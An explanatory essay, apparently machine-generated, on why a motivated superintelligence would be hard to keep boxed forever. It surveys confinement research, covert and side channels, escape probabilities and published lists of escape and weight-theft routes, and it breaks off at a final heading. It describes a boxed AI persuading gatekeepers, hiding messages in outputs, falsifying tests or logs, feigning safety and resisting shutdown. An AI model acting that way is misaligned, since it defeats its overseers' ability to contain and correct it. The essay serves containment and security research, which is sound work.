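# Why a motivated superintelligence would be hard to keep boxed forever: the argument from known escape channels

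## What does it mean to keep an AI in a box?

AI boxing means running an AI inside an environment, the box, that stops it from affecting the outside world or sending information to it, except through outputs its operators have approved. Many writers say containment or confinement instead, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms.

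A box can be hardware or software. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) gives an example of each: a metal enclosure that blocks an AI's radio emissions, and code that prevents it from moving physical objects. The usual box for today's models is a sandbox, a software environment that restricts what a program can reach. A stricter arrangement adds an air gap, meaning no network connection links the computer to the outside. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes confinement as also including strict control over the information that crosses the boundary. Incoming information needs control too, because an AI that learns about the outside world may learn where its box is weak.

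The hard case is boxing a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Here, such an AI is "motivated" if it has goals it could better achieve outside the box and it acts on them. This doesn't imply that it has feelings or resents captivity, and a chess program is motivated to protect its king in much the same sense.

### Lampson's confinement problem

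The problem of confining a program is older than the worry about superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered ordinary commercial software. He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program on a shared computer, for example to calculate taxes. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but they don't protect the data the customer had to hand over. The program may have been written to send its owner that data. The customer might notice a wrong tax calculation, but a leak usually leaves no trace. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot leak the data.

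Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. Some are obvious, such as a message to the owner or a file the owner can read later. The bill is less obvious. The owner has to receive a copy, so a program that sets the exact amount can use it to send him information. Lampson estimated that the customer could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) by restricting the form of bills, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. The most obscure leak on his list was the load a program places on the shared machine, which other programs can detect.

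He then looked for rules that would block these paths. *Total isolation* forbids the confined program to call any other program. This guarantees confinement but is impractical, because a program on a shared computer depends on the supervisor (today, the operating system) for almost everything it does. *Transitivity* is looser and lets the confined program call other programs, as long as each of them is either trusted or also confined. The supervisor can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

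*Masking* means that the customer, not the program, determines what goes into the bill and every other channel that reaches the outside. Lampson admitted that letting customers write their own bills seems absurd, but pointed out that purchase orders already work this way. The buyer computes the price from published terms, and the seller can refuse the order. *Enforcement* means that the supervisor makes the program's behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down. This can be demanding. If the customer will tolerate some leakage, a less demanding option is to limit the channel's capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which it can carry information reliably.

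Lampson was fairly hopeful about confinement. He thought the number of channels through a supervisor was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so the designer has to list them and block each one. But he conceded that nobody is likely to have a rigorous way of finding every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) extends the problem to systems of AI agents and takes Lampson to have suspected that guaranteed confinement may be routinely impossible in moderately complex systems. That reading is more pessimistic than the 1973 text quite supports, though Lampson's concession makes it understandable.

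### Overt, covert and side channels

An escape channel is any route by which a boxed AI could send out information or copies of itself, or gain control over something outside. The terms for routes that carry information come largely from Lampson, and a prison illustrates most of them.

An overt channel, which Lampson called a legitimate channel, is an output the designers intended. Examples include the letters a prisoner may send through the censor and a chatbot's text answers. The channel is still overt if a permitted letter has a hidden meaning or the amount of a bill encodes a message.

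A covert channel is a route that a program inside the box can use to send information, though nobody meant it for communication, much as a prisoner might tap on the water pipes. NIST, the US standards agency, adds in its glossary entry *covert channel* that two parties cooperate and neither exceeds its own access rights, so checking permissions alone would reveal nothing wrong. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy contrasts a text terminal, which the box's designers put there for the AI to use, with a processor's cooling fan, which they did not think of as a means of communication.

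A side channel is an unintended leak of information from a machine's normal operation, for instance through timing or heat. Neighbours can similarly infer from dark windows and a full letterbox that a family is away, though nobody in the family has signalled anything. Training Camp's glossary entry *Covert Channel* distinguishes side channels from covert channels by whether the sender signals deliberately. The heat of a busy processor is therefore a side channel unless something inside the machine is trying to signal with it, which would make it a covert channel.

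### From leaky programs to AI

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied Lampson's problem to AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is in charge of the confinement. The word "leakproofing" came from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had proposed in 2010 that developers restrict the first AI systems to simulated worlds until people fully understood how they behaved.

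Yampolskiy restated Lampson's rules more or less unchanged, but applied them to a different situation. In Lampson's case, the program's owner plans the leak in advance, the program merely carries it out, and only the customer's data is at stake. An AI may itself search for a leak after the box is finished, and the stakes include whatever it goes on to do outside. A boxed AI may be easier to contain in one respect, because a covert channel is of little use for sending a message without a receiver. Lampson's program has an owner waiting for the message, but the AI may at first have nobody listening outside.

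A more formal version appears in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which requires that a "contained machine" leak no classified information through its answers or through the way it computes them. If everything about the real world is classified, a completely contained machine can't help with any real problem. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, quotes Chalmers's earlier point that a box that let nothing out would be impossible "or at least pointless", because nobody could interact with the system inside or even observe it. A useful box therefore needs at least one deliberate opening.

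### Three things a box might prevent

People use "escape" for three quite different failures, and a box can be good against one and poor against another.

One way for an AI to escape is for a copy of it to get out. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has the weights can run a copy. Exfiltrating the weights, which means moving them out of a protected system, is therefore enough for an escape, even if the original never leaves its machine. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that software that can duplicate itself may have little reason to preserve one particular running instance, because its goals are served as long as something with those goals carries on.

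An AI could also escape by gaining control over outside systems, such as other computers or machinery, while staying where it is. It would typically need a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the design is meant to prevent.

In the remaining failure, which requires no technical flaw, the AI influences people through the answers it is allowed to give. The person at risk is the gatekeeper, who can read its output or let it out. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house with only limited data access to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He thought that the prisoner, given years of subjective time, would surely come up with helpful advice that incidentally led to release. The AI can also affect people while still in its box if they follow its bad advice. Armstrong,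 Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable challenges in controlling even this narrow design.

These failures differ enormously in how much information has to cross the boundary. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and the only leak has a capacity of one bit per second. Copying the weights out would take about 250,000 years, while sending a message of a thousand characters would take a little over two hours. A limit on capacity can therefore rule out theft of the weights but do almost nothing to prevent persuasion. Schroeder de Witt makes the general point that limiting how much information leaks does not limit the harm if the sender can choose which bits to send, since even a single bit can sometimes be damaging.

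### For a test, for a period of use, or for ever

How long the box has to hold also matters a lot, and authors who seem to disagree about boxing often have different durations in mind.

Babcock and colleagues propose keeping an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI of roughly human ability at most cognitive tasks) in a box while its developers test whether it is safe. They call containment "not a long-term solution" and expect other properties of the AI to make the box unnecessary eventually. The AI might learn and pursue what humans value, or at least not resist when people correct its faults. The box must also protect the tests. An air gap keeps an AI off the internet, but it doesn't stop the AI from tampering with the monitoring equipment or the results. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend defence in depth, which means using several dissimilar barriers so that a flaw in one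 is not enough for an escape.

Boxing for a period of use is more demanding, because the operators now want a steady supply of useful answers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) ranks systems by "escape potential", from conventional software at level 0 up to level 3, where indefinite confinement is impossible but people can still benefit from a contained AGI in a limited capacity. (The same guide describes the AI of its day as either making no attempt to escape or lacking the ability to break out of simulations, a description that the incidents of 2026 have overtaken.)

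A partial safeguard is worth less when an AI must stay boxed forever. A leak of one bit per second releases at most 36,000 bits during a ten-hour test, but the total has no upper limit if the boxing never ends. Yampolskiy, who did as much as anyone to formalise the problem, calls secure long-term confinement unlikely. He hopes his protocol for safer communication with a boxed AI will give researchers a little more time to find something better.

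### Why an AI might seek to leave

None of this would matter much if a superintelligence were willing to stay in its box. But there is reason to expect it to try to leave, even without malice or anything like a human longing for freedom.

Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. If its operators switch it off, it calculates no more of them, so it has a reason to keep running. It could calculate faster with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. If somebody rewrote its goal, it would stop caring about pi, which would be a loss judged by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent interference. It could do all of this more easily from outside the box. The same argument applies to an AI that wanted to make paperclips or cure a disease. Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate goals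 raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an AI with an apparently modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, provided the checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

The idea goes back to Stephen Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". Babcock and his co-authors turned it into a working assumption for people who build containers. Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), starts from considerable uncertainty about the motivations of future AGIs. It holds only that AGIs may pose security risks in some plausible scenarios, and that prudent teams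 will therefore test them before use. In their 2017 guidelines, they are more definite. They list self-defence, self-improvement, self-replication and resource acquisition as likely subgoals, and argue that an unsafe AGI with these subgoals would probably try to falsify the tests so that researchers think it safe, hide dormant copies of itself, and hack computers on the internet.

Bostrom notes that an AI whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate for as long as cooperation is the best way to get more of them, and stop as soon as it is in a situation where something else works better. Good conduct inside the box is then weak evidence about conduct outside it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to watch a boxed AI until it has earned trust.

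Intelligence need not bring any such drives, and Bostrom's own paper provides much of the support for this objection. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. People usually cite it to argue that a very intelligent AI need not be kind, but it is equally a reason to doubt that such an AI must be grasping. Designers could build an AI that places no final value on its own survival. The instrumental case for survival depends on having a goal that extends some way into the future, so an AI that cared only about the answer it is giving now would gain little by getting out. An agent may also gain too little from extra resources to justify acquiring them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns because it's usually sensible given what else they want, not because they have a drive to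 do it.

The objection has merit, because "a wide range of final goals" describes the goals an AI could have, not how common they are among the systems companies train. Training might mostly produce the harmless exceptions, but we can't tell from the philosophical argument whether it does. Omohundro's proviso leaves room for designers to remove the tendencies, but they would have to know they had succeeded, and Babcock and colleagues want the test box so that designers can find out. They would plan for the drives in any case, because even if the thesis is false, assuming it gives an upper bound on how hard containment could be. The argument against permanent boxing depends on the premise that the AI has the motive. Someone who rejects that premise has a reason to think the box may be unnecessary, but hasn't yet given any reason to think it would hold.

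## How does the argument from escape channels run?

A motive to leave is of no use to an AI unless there is also a way out. The argument from escape channels aims to show that there will be one, at least if the box has to hold forever. It has seven premises:

1. The box holds only if every escape channel is closed.
2. The AI needs only one open channel.
3. People already know of many channels.
4. The list of known channels is incomplete.
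5. A superintelligence is better at finding channels than the people who made the list.
6. It has a motive to look for them.
7. Permanent boxing gives it unlimited time to look.

The conclusion is that it will very probably find an open channel sooner or later, so permanent boxing will very probably fail.

The argument can be drawn as a fault tree, a diagram of how events combine to cause a failure. Every escape channel sits under a single OR gate, which means any one of them is enough for the AI to escape. An escape would not necessarily lead to disaster. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, the failure of containment is one of six conditions under AND gates, which require all their conditions to be met. Another of the six is that people have failed to make the AI's goals safe.

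### What each premise contributes

The first two premises are similar but distinct, because a channel can be open without being much use to the AI. For example, a leak might be too slow for stealing a model's weights. Someone who rejects the first premise can tolerate that leak and concentrate on more dangerous ones. Someone who rejects the second can put several barriers in a row, so that the AI has to find a flaw in each.

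The second premise also assumes that an escape is final. If people could reliably recapture an escaped AI, one open channel would be a setback they could learn from. A company that discovers a hacker in its network can usually throw the hacker out, repair the flaw and carry on. Cybersecurity therefore tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, but *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argues that AI safety needs the number to be zero, because a single failure of a superintelligent system could leave no chance of recovery.

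If there were only a handful of channels, designers could spend years on each. That would weaken the argument but not refute it, since a box with one opening still fails if that opening is bad enough. A long list strengthens the argument partly because it gives designers more work, and partly because it makes it easier to believe that there are channels nobody has listed.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes several ways a boxed AI might escape, which *A Model of Pathways* summarises. The AI might trick its gatekeepers, or pretend to malfunction so that people temporarily disable the containment. Designers can prepare for both of these known methods. If the list of methods were complete, closing the box would be a large but finite job, and any failures would come from poor workmanship. But Bostrom also includes ways of interacting with the outside world that the designers failed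 to anticipate, which are much harder to prepare for.

The premise about searching is true almost by definition, because looking for flaws in a system is a cognitive task and a superintelligence exceeds the best humans at virtually all such tasks. But being better at searching helps only if there is a flaw to find. No superintelligence could beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can always force a draw. The designers also have advantages that don't depend on intelligence. They choose the box, have its plans and can inspect it from outside, while the AI may know little about the machine it runs on. If the AI were no better at searching than the designers, an unlisted channel might well go unnoticed for a very long time.

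An AI with no motive to escape would not use even an open channel to do so. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) attribute such a motive only to *some* natural goal systems. That is enough to justify precautions but not to predict that a particular AI will try to escape, and the full argument requires that prediction.

Finally, the argument changes if the box doesn't have to last forever. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes a popular model of accidents in which each layer of safety is a slice of Swiss cheese with moving holes, which eventually line up however many slices there are. It also reports a reply by Shrivastava and colleagues that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the wait is far longer than the system will be in use. This reply fails for permanent boxing, because the system is always in use. If "permanent" really means a century or two, the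 reply could work, and the question is then how likely the box is to fail in that period.

### The arithmetic of many channels

Suppose a box has *n* channels, and the designers close each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that they close all of them is *qⁿ*. With 40 channels and a 99% chance of closing each, that is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one channel is open.

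| Chance that each channel is closed | All 40 closed | All 100 closed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 99% |

To be 99% sure that all 40 are closed, the designers could afford to miss each channel only about one time in 4,000.

The risk of escape also accumulates over time. If a box has a 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. After 69 years it is more likely than not to have failed, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. A lower constant risk slows the decline, but the chance that the box holds still falls towards zero.

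Multiplying the results of the two calculations would be a mistake, because the channel the AI finds in year 30 may be one the designers failed to close, and the product would then count the same flaw twice.

### How much depends on the assumptions

All of these percentages come from invented values of *q* and of the yearly risk. *A Model of Pathways* assigns no probabilities to its events, because many of them are highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would take significant research. Raising *q* from 99% to 99.9% per channel raises the result for 40 channels from 67% to 96%, and it's hard to imagine an inspection that could reliably tell a 99% channel from a 99.9% one. The value of *q* also depends on who is trying to get out, since a channel that is closed to a human hacker can be open to a superintelligence. Choosing *q* therefore requires a judgement about how good the AI is at searching.

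The value of *n* depends on how finely the channels are divided. One author might count radio emissions as a single channel, and another might split them into ten. Splitting a channel doesn't make the box less secure, so if the single channel had a 99% chance of being closed, each of the ten should get about 99.9%. Keeping 99% for each of the ten would be too pessimistic.

Independence is also a questionable assumption. The same team, with the same budget and habits, usually works on all the channels, so its successes will tend to be correlated. At one extreme, the team closes either all the channels or none, and the chance of a sound box is 99% however many channels there are. At the other extreme, the team never makes two mistakes in the same box, and the chance that all 40 channels are closed is 60%, slightly worse than the 67% for independent channels. (With 100 channels it is zero, because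 there is always exactly one mistake.) Independence is therefore a fairly pessimistic assumption for 40 channels, at least if each has a 99% chance of being closed.

However, *qⁿ* covers only the channels the designers tried to close. Suppose there are five more that nobody listed, and each has a 90% chance of being closed by accident. The chance that the whole box is closed then falls from 67% to about 40%.

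The argument's most important assumption about permanent boxing is that the yearly risk stays constant. If the designers keep improving the box, so that the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that the box ever fails is only about 2%. So unlimited time doesn't guarantee an escape if the yearly risk falls fast enough.

The yearly risk might also rise. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently, and warns that a good safety record can make an organisation complacent. Meanwhile, the AI may be learning about its box. If the yearly risk doubles every decade, from 1% in the first to 16% in the fifth, the chance of the box lasting 50 years is about 4%, compared with 61% if the risk stays at 1%. Drift isn't inevitable, since the paper also discusses organisations that avoid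 major accidents for long periods through continuous training, redundancy and careful procedures, but people would have to keep resisting it for as long as the box is in use.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk makes the box somewhat more likely to last. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of lasting a century is about 53% instead of 37%, because the safer kind of box would very probably last that long. A box still intact after a century would have an 86% chance of being the safer kind. However, the box would also stay intact if the AI were waiting for a better opportunity to escape.

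### Vinge's fast prisoner

An early version of the argument appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which replies to the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler. Drexler had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people safely examine and use the results of superhuman machines. Vinge answered that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He gave the example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters and gives them advice that leads to his release.

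At that speed, ten years of thought take just over five minutes of the masters' time, and a week gives the prisoner about 19,000 years. Vinge's argument therefore doesn't depend on the box being permanent, nor does it require many channels, since the prisoner's advice goes through one that the masters opened on purpose.

But the difference in speed is also a handicap for the prisoner. If the masters take an hour to write a reply, the prisoner waits 114 years for it. The prisoner has plenty of time to think but few chances to try something on the masters and see how they react. Thought alone might not reveal what a particular gatekeeper would fall for.

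Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human's "weak superhumanity" and expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would think better as well as faster. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. If it wouldn't, speed alone may not be enough to find a way out. A strongly superhuman mind might find one quickly, and people would be about as likely to foresee it as a dog would be to foresee a human insight.

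Vinge objected separately to rules built into the machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous kind. The same pressure could apply to a box, since it also makes an AI less useful. Boxing can therefore end because the owners decide to open the box, a possibility that none of the seven premises covers.

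### Yampolskiy on waiting longer

Yampolskiy's versions of the argument are more sweeping. He and Spellchecker list picked locks, escapes from supermax prisons, emptied bank vaults and broken cryptographic protocols, and claim that in thousands of years no attempt at security has avoided eventual failure. From this they derive what they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security, that every security system will eventually fail.

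This is a thesis, as Yampolskiy later called it, rather than a mathematical theorem. No observation could refute it, because any unpicked lock might still be picked later. People also replace many locks before anyone picks them. The examples do show that security measures often fail when determined people have a long time to work on them. That supports the argument, but it doesn't tell us how long a particular box will last.

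Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, applies the idea to boxing and calls it "uncontainability". He moves in one sentence from the finding that boxing is unlikely to succeed to the conclusion that powerful AI systems are uncontainable. The passage's evidence supports the first claim better than the second. It includes a reported consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain confinement, and a warning from Pittman and colleagues that an AGI may eventually leak across its containment barrier.

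Yampolskiy adds that there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. He doesn't count a baby as a counterexample, because its much more intelligent parents serve its interests without being under its control. He also argues that whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so people would need a second superintelligence to control the first, a third to control the second, and so on without end. This regress is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to supervise an AI by understanding its plans. It is less of a problem for physical confinement, because a barrier doesn't need to be more intelligent than the AI it contains. But people have to design the barrier and read what comes through it, and the AI might outthink them.

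### Bostrom's verdict on boxing

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarises the two approaches in Bostrom's 2014 book as "capability control", which limits what an AI can do, and "motivation selection", which tries to give it goals that are in people's interest. Boxing is a form of capability control, and Bostrom recommends it only as a supplement to motivation selection. An escape may do little harm if the AI has good goals, but if it doesn't, the box at best postpones the problem.

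He was blunter the following year, when Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quoted him as saying that people can't expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time", since it might trick its human gatekeepers. This claim goes further than the seven premises, which give little reason to expect an escape within days, and it depends mainly on how easily a superintelligence could manipulate people. But Bostrom allowed that restrictions could be useful in the early stages of development, presumably before the AI is clever enough to trick people. Yampolskiy (2022) writes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that capability control is generally agreed to be a temporary measure at best.

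### Improbable or impossible?

This argument is different from the claim that boxing is logically impossible. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper quotes a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. "Impossible" can mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that."

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue mathematically that strict containment would require simulating a program that includes every program a universal computer can run, and that this is infeasible in theory as well as in practice. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list uncontainability among the proven results and explain it as the inability to recognise a superintelligence's intent ahead of time and so stop it from harming people. The result therefore concerns predicting what a program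 will do, not how many escape channels a box has, and Yampolskiy notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

The argument from escape channels doesn't rest on an impossibility proof and doesn't need one. Even if somebody proved that a perfect box could exist, people would still have to build it correctly and maintain it for as long as the AI was inside. But because the argument is about probability, it gets weaker with every improvement to the box, which an impossibility proof would not. If designers cut the number of channels from 40 to 10 and still had a 99% chance of closing each one, the chance of closing them all would rise from 67% to 90%.

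## Which escape channels have been published?

The claim that people already know of many escape channels is the easiest of the seven premises to check, because security researchers publish lists of them. However, the lists differ in what they count, and most cover ways for thieves to reach an AI rather than ways for an AI to get out.

### RAND's 38 ways to steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to steal the weights of an advanced AI model. It sorts them into nine categories that cover much more than hacking.

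| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw on a machine nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate weakness in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A less secure copy of the same data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Inferring a model's weights from its answers |
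| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Suppliers who have access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

RAND's team used published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. The team included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched for attacks that weren't public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 vectors. RAND says the list is not exhaustive, and assumes that other vectors exist which security experts don't yet know about.

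The experts also estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each vector is to work for each of five classes of attacker. A score of 4 or 5 means at least a 60% chance of success. The totals below count the scores of 4 or 5 in RAND's table.

| Class of attacker | Roughly comparable to | Vectors scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 0 of 38 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2 of 38 |
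| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | 13 of 38 |
| Leading cyber institutions, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 18 of 38 |
| Top cyber institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 29 of 38 |

The two vectors that already work for a lone professional are known flaws in machines nobody has updated and "social engineering", which means deceiving people into giving access. More exotic methods, such as side-channel attacks, are less likely to work, with a 40–60% chance for the strongest class of attacker and 20–40% for the next class down.

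These are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed less about the strongest attackers than about weaker ones. The estimates are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security, except where a vector targets a particular defence. A purpose-built box should be more secure. Still, the totals show how much *q*, the chance that a given channel is closed, depends on the attacker. The number of vectors that will probably work against such a company rises from none of the 38 for the weakest attackers to 29 for the strongest.

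Nobody scored a superintelligence. The last row, for top intelligence agencies, is an imperfect stand-in because a boxed AI could be much cleverer but would have no buildings, vehicles or agents in the field.

### Why 44 is not an increase on 38

In July 2026, RAND published a second list, with 44 vectors in the same nine categories, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues). This list is about protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Because the earlier list was about protecting something else, the six additional vectors don't show that attackers found six new methods in two years.

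Weights fill terabytes and sit on servers that a company can guard. An insight may be in a document, a chat message or a researcher's head, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass it on. Watching and listening therefore matter much more for insights than for weights. The category for nontrivial access to data or networks has nine vectors for insights, compared with three for weights, and human intelligence has seven, compared with five.

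Matched by name, 30 vectors appear on both lists, eight were dropped and 14 are new. Only six of the 14 are marked as specific to insights, including former employees and "shoulder surfing" (reading a screen over someone's shoulder). Password cracking is one of the eight that were dropped, although people still crack passwords.

Which list is more relevant to boxing depends on what the AI is trying to get out. The 2024 list fits better if the AI needs to move its own weights. If a short message would serve its purpose, the 2026 list fits better, because the AI's problem is then more like that of a person smuggling out an insight.

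### Lists that start from the box

Two other catalogues begin with the test environment. One of them, *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), describes ten classes of threat to the environments used to test AI systems. It uses "sandbox" broadly, to include simulators and supervised robot trials as well as restricted software environments.

The ten classes differ largely in who is acting. Only one covers the AI under test, which may hide unsafe behaviour, misuse its tools or escape its constraints. The others include outside hackers, other customers on the same hardware, insiders who alter records, and suppliers of tampered components. One class consists of decision-makers who mistake a narrow test for proof that a system is safe, which is a real danger but doesn't let information out of the box.

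The paper's single class for the AI itself covers its tools, web browser, files, command line and robot controls. A list organised by route would probably list each separately. The paper also separates breaches of the box from corruption of the evidence, since an experiment can confine an AI completely and still leave a misleading record of what it did.

A set of slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* comes closest to a list of escape channels, because it starts with the AI inside the container. The slides cover sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones), air gaps, radio emissions, persuasion and messages hidden in outputs. They also list seven things a container should guarantee. One is the absence of unexpected input or output channels, and others include accurate logs, reliable tripwires and a secure way to reset the system. Accurate logs matter because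 an AI that could falsify them might mislead its operators into letting it out.

### The channels by kind

Regrouping the entries into seven kinds makes the lists easier to compare. The years below are the dates of public cases, but several of the kinds are much older.

Software flaws are the most ordinary escape channel. Babcock and colleagues searched the public register of known vulnerabilities for products used to build boxes. Every major product they checked had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. The slides cite flaws with register numbers going back to 2006, some in programs for displaying text. AI adds another difficulty because it usually runs on graphics processors. A former Nvidia programmer quoted in the slides put the driver for such a processor at one to two million lines of code, plus about another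 million for each programming interface it supports.

The standard defence combines installing updates promptly with tightly limiting what each program may do. Singh and colleagues list unknown flaws and configuration mistakes as the remaining risk. Babcock and colleagues thought people could probably find and fix every flaw easy enough for a human to find, but they saw no reason to think that any of the products would ever withstand an intelligence greater than ours.

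A flaw in a chip can undermine a program that contains no mistakes. Kim and colleagues published a well-known example in memory chips in 2014. The usual protection against leaks between customers who share a machine is to give sensitive work its own hardware. That removes the other customers but doesn't repair the chip, and Singh and colleagues warn that cloud providers' internal arrangements may be opaque to the people who rely on them.

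Physical emissions can cross an air gap. A working computer gives off heat, sound and radio waves, which a suitable receiver nearby may be able to pick up. A 2015 paper by Guri and colleagues demonstrated this with radio. Shielding is the standard defence, but it is expensive and disruptive enough that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it only among the measures for resisting state attackers. People also carry storage devices across air gaps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the security company ESET, which identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to cross them.

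The supply chain is everything in the box that somebody else made. Lampson's 1973 tax program already posed this problem, because the customer was running a stranger's code. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues showed that tampered training files could lead a coding assistant to suggest insecure code. Developers defend themselves by keeping an inventory of components and checking digital signatures, which prove that a component hasn't changed since its supplier signed it, but not that it was harmless when signed.

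Stolen credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) work without any security flaw, because the system accepts whoever holds them. In 2025, researchers showed that GitHub's coding assistant could leak keys from private code. The standard defence is to issue credentials that expire quickly and permit only one narrow task. An AI whose work requires outside services will often still need some credentials, and Singh and colleagues note that legitimate access can still leak through outputs.

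Insiders were a security problem long before computers. They may help an attacker for money, out of conviction, under threat or without realising it. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen, who spied for money, and US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for taking bribes to pass information to China. Organisations vet their staff and limit what any one person knows or can do alone, but these measures are not fully reliable. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. For a boxed AI, the equivalent is a gatekeeper it has persuaded to help. People have tried to reproduce this in role-playing experiments.

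The final channel is the AI's permitted outputs. Lampson's example of the bill whose amount carries a message also dates from 1973. In a modern case, which involved theft rather than escape, researchers recovered part of the weights of some OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries and studying the answers. The strictest defence in the slides is to ask the AI only a few multiple-choice questions, leaving no room for hidden messages or tricks. This limits the channel but also rules out most of what people would want a superintelligence for. Babcock and colleagues also suggest adding noise to outputs to destroy hidden messages, but noise would do little against advice that is harmful when taken at face value.

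### Which of them would help an AI already inside?

Much of RAND's list of 38 vectors is of limited use to a boxed AI, because an outsider's main difficulty is getting in and the AI is already inside. The AI could not use nine of the vectors without an outside accomplice. The seven for physical access need a person to carry them out, "candidate placement" needs a trained agent who can get a job at the company, and "organizational leverage" needs an institution that can make investments or grants. If the AI persuaded someone to become its accomplice, persuasion would be the main escape channel.

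Other vectors can be used to get into a system or out of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that unusual access to a network can be used to enter a system and then to carry information out. A flaw in a sandbox is at least as useful to a program inside it as to a hacker outside, who would have to reach the sandbox first.

RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same class of threat as a crime syndicate with a million dollars, because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The employee has far less money and expertise but already has access. A boxed AI may have a similar advantage, though how much depends on what its operators let it use.

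RAND's low scores for side channels may also be too reassuring, because they assume an attacker who has to interpret whatever a machine happens to leak. An AI inside the machine could signal on purpose, which would presumably make the receiver's task easier. However, the AI would still need a receiver, which the attacker in RAND's scenario brings with him.

The 38 also leave out some routes open to an AI, because RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It excluded the misuse of interfaces that customers may legitimately use, so the list does not cover an AI that stays where it is and gives its users harmful advice. The list also does not cover an AI that takes control of outside equipment without moving its weights, except where the same technique would help a thief.

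### One channel or many?

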